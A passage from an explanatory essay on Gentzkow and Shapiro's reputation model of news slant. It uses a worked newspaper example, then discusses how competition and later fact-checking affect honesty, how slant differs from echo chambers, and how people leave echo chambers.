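The survey figures come from *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005), which offers a different explanation of one-sided news. The paper begins with reports of a 2003 battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra. Fox News reported that US forces had killed at least 54 Iraqis while fighting off ambushes. Al Jazeera reported that the only bodies at the hospital were those of civilians. The outlets had the same underlying facts but gave very different impressions.

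Outlets may slant their reports because readers enjoy agreeable news, but Gentzkow and Shapiro show that outlets that want only profit can have a reason to slant them even if readers want only the truth. In their model, readers don't know whether an outlet is excellent or ordinary. An excellent outlet always learns the truth and prints it, while an ordinary one is sometimes wrong about the facts and may print something other than what it found.

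Suppose a town's readers are 70% sure that a new bypass has reduced traffic, and think there is a 50% chance that the local newspaper is excellent. An ordinary paper's findings are right 80% of the time. If ordinary papers printed all their findings honestly, readers would expect the following in 1,000 such cases.

| Report | From an excellent paper | From an ordinary paper | Chance that a paper printing this is excellent |
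|---|---|---|---|
| The bypass worked | 700 | 620 | 53% |
| The bypass failed | 300 | 380 | 44% |

An ordinary paper reports failure more often than a better paper because it makes most of its mistakes on the 700 occasions when the bypass worked. Readers are therefore right to treat a report of failure as a sign of a worse paper. If an ordinary paper started with the same expectations as its readers and then finds that the bypass failed, it is 63% sure of the failure. But its reputation will be 53% if it prints that the bypass worked, compared with 44% if it reports the failure.

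Ordinary papers can't always do this. If they never reported failure, only excellent papers would, and a report of failure would prove that a paper was excellent. The two reports are equally good for a paper's reputation when ordinary papers also report success 70% of the time:

0.62 + 0.38 × share of unwelcome findings reversed = 0.70.

The share is 0.08/0.38, or about 21%. In general, if *h* is the readers' prior for the answer they favour and *x* is the ordinary paper's accuracy,

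share reversed = (2*h* − 1)(1 − *x*) / (*h*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *h*)*x*),

for *h* between 0.5 and *x*. Papers slant more when readers are more confident, and less when their own information is better. Readers who are evenly divided in their own minds give a paper no reason to slant.

In the example, slanting lowers an ordinary newspaper's overall accuracy only from 80% to 78%, but the newspaper reports a failed bypass 63% of the time instead of 80%. Readers therefore lose most when their expectations are wrong. News that confirms their expectations also becomes weaker evidence. A report of success has a likelihood ratio of 2.3 instead of 4, while a report of failure still has a ratio of 4. The newspaper may lose too, because readers would pay more for honest reports, but it can't easily convince them that its reports are honest.

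### When honesty pays

This changes if readers may later learn the truth. In the model, an excellent paper is never wrong, so any exposed error proves that a paper is ordinary. The table shows the reputation an ordinary paper can expect after it finds that the bypass failed, if readers assume that papers report honestly.

| | Prints that it worked | Prints that it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Readers never learn the truth | 53% | 44% |
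| Readers always learn the truth | 20% | 35% |

A newspaper that cares about its average reputation does best to report honestly when readers have more than about a 38% chance of learning the truth. Below that, it still slants some reports, but fewer than it would if readers could never learn the truth.

Weather forecasts are checked within a day, and they are well calibrated. When forecasters give a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. But people also have practical reasons to want accurate forecasts, so Gentzkow and Shapiro also looked at sport, where people have strong feelings and less depends on the prediction. *New York Times* sports editors' picks from 1994 to 2000 showed no overall favouritism towards the city's two American football teams.

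Competition can make a newspaper more accurate because a rival can expose its errors. Suppose each rival gives a reader a 15% chance of learning the truth. One rival isn't enough to make the paper report accurately, but three raise the chance to 39%, which is just enough. The rivals report accurately to protect their own reputations. If one company owned all the papers and readers judged them together, the papers would do better to confirm one another's mistakes, and adding more papers wouldn't improve accuracy.

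Gentzkow and Shapiro found that in 2000, local television stations gave George W. Bush and Al Gore more equal speaking time in markets with more news broadcasts. This held after allowing for region, population and income, but the study covered only 58 markets, and equal speaking time doesn't show that coverage was accurate.

Competition may also split the audience. Suppose half the town is 70% sure that the bypass worked, half is 70% sure that it failed, and each person reads only one paper. Each group expects a paper that slants towards its view to be right 78% of the time, and one that slants the other way to be right 69% of the time. Two papers can therefore each keep one group and slant towards it. The model also allows outcomes in which everyone reads honest news, so competition doesn't have to divide readers.

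In a later study, Gentzkow and Shapiro measured newspapers' slant by counting phrases that politicians of one party favoured, such as "personal accounts" for privatised social security. They compared slant with political donations in the areas each paper served, according to Marginal Revolution's *Is “media bias” just good business?* (2006). The Chicago Maroon reported that readers' preferences explained a paper's slant better than its owners' politics did. This is good evidence that papers adapt to readers, but a taste for agreeable news would produce the same pattern. Competition could help separate the two explanations. Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer, who assume such a taste, predict that competition makes papers follow their readers' opinions more closely, whereas in the reputation model it can make them more honest.

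### Telling the two mechanisms apart

An echo chamber's leader changes whom the audience trusts and can keep repeating the same message, while a slanting outlet changes its message without trying to change whom the audience trusts. To find out which is happening, researchers would need to track the audience's trust and the outlet's reports over time. If people start distrusting other sources after they begin following a leader, the leader may have taught them to. Randomly assigning people to follow the leader would be a better test, since people who already distrust outsiders may seek such leaders out. If an outlet's reports change when its audience changes but its owner does not, the outlet is probably adapting to its audience. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, CNN displayed an American flag prominently on its domestic channel but soon dropped it from its international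 one.

Another test is to show people clear proof that their favourite outlet made a mistake. Readers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model would trust the outlet less, but members of an echo chamber would be more likely to distrust whoever supplied the proof. Researchers could also show people an outside source that agrees with them on some question. Ordinary readers should trust that source more, while people who have learned that all outsiders are malicious may suspect a trick.

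The two mechanisms can work together, because an outlet that discredits its critics is less likely to be caught slanting. If the bypass paper has three independent rivals but persuades its readers to ignore two of them, the chance that a reader learns the truth falls from 39% to 15%, and slanting again benefits the paper.

More varied sources should be enough to burst a bubble. Checking claims sooner and keeping competing outlets under separate owners would help reduce slant. Neither remedy is likely to work in an echo chamber, because its members distrust the new sources and the checkers. Source labels have had mixed results in trials, and they face the same difficulty in an echo chamber because the labeller is another outsider.

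In principle, members could escape by suspending all their beliefs and starting again with the same tentative trust in every source. Nguyen calls this a "social epistemic reboot", but accepts that members seldom have any reason to try it. An outsider may first have to win their trust. Derek Black, whose father was a neo-Nazi, became a star of white nationalist radio as a teenager. Most students at Black's college shunned Black, but Matthew Stevenson, who is Jewish, began inviting Black to Shabbat dinners. Black slowly came to trust Stevenson, and over several years rejected the movement. One case can't show how often this works, but Stevenson had an advantage over a newspaper or a fact-checker because Black could see directly how Stevenson behaved, and didn't have to take another outsider's word for it.
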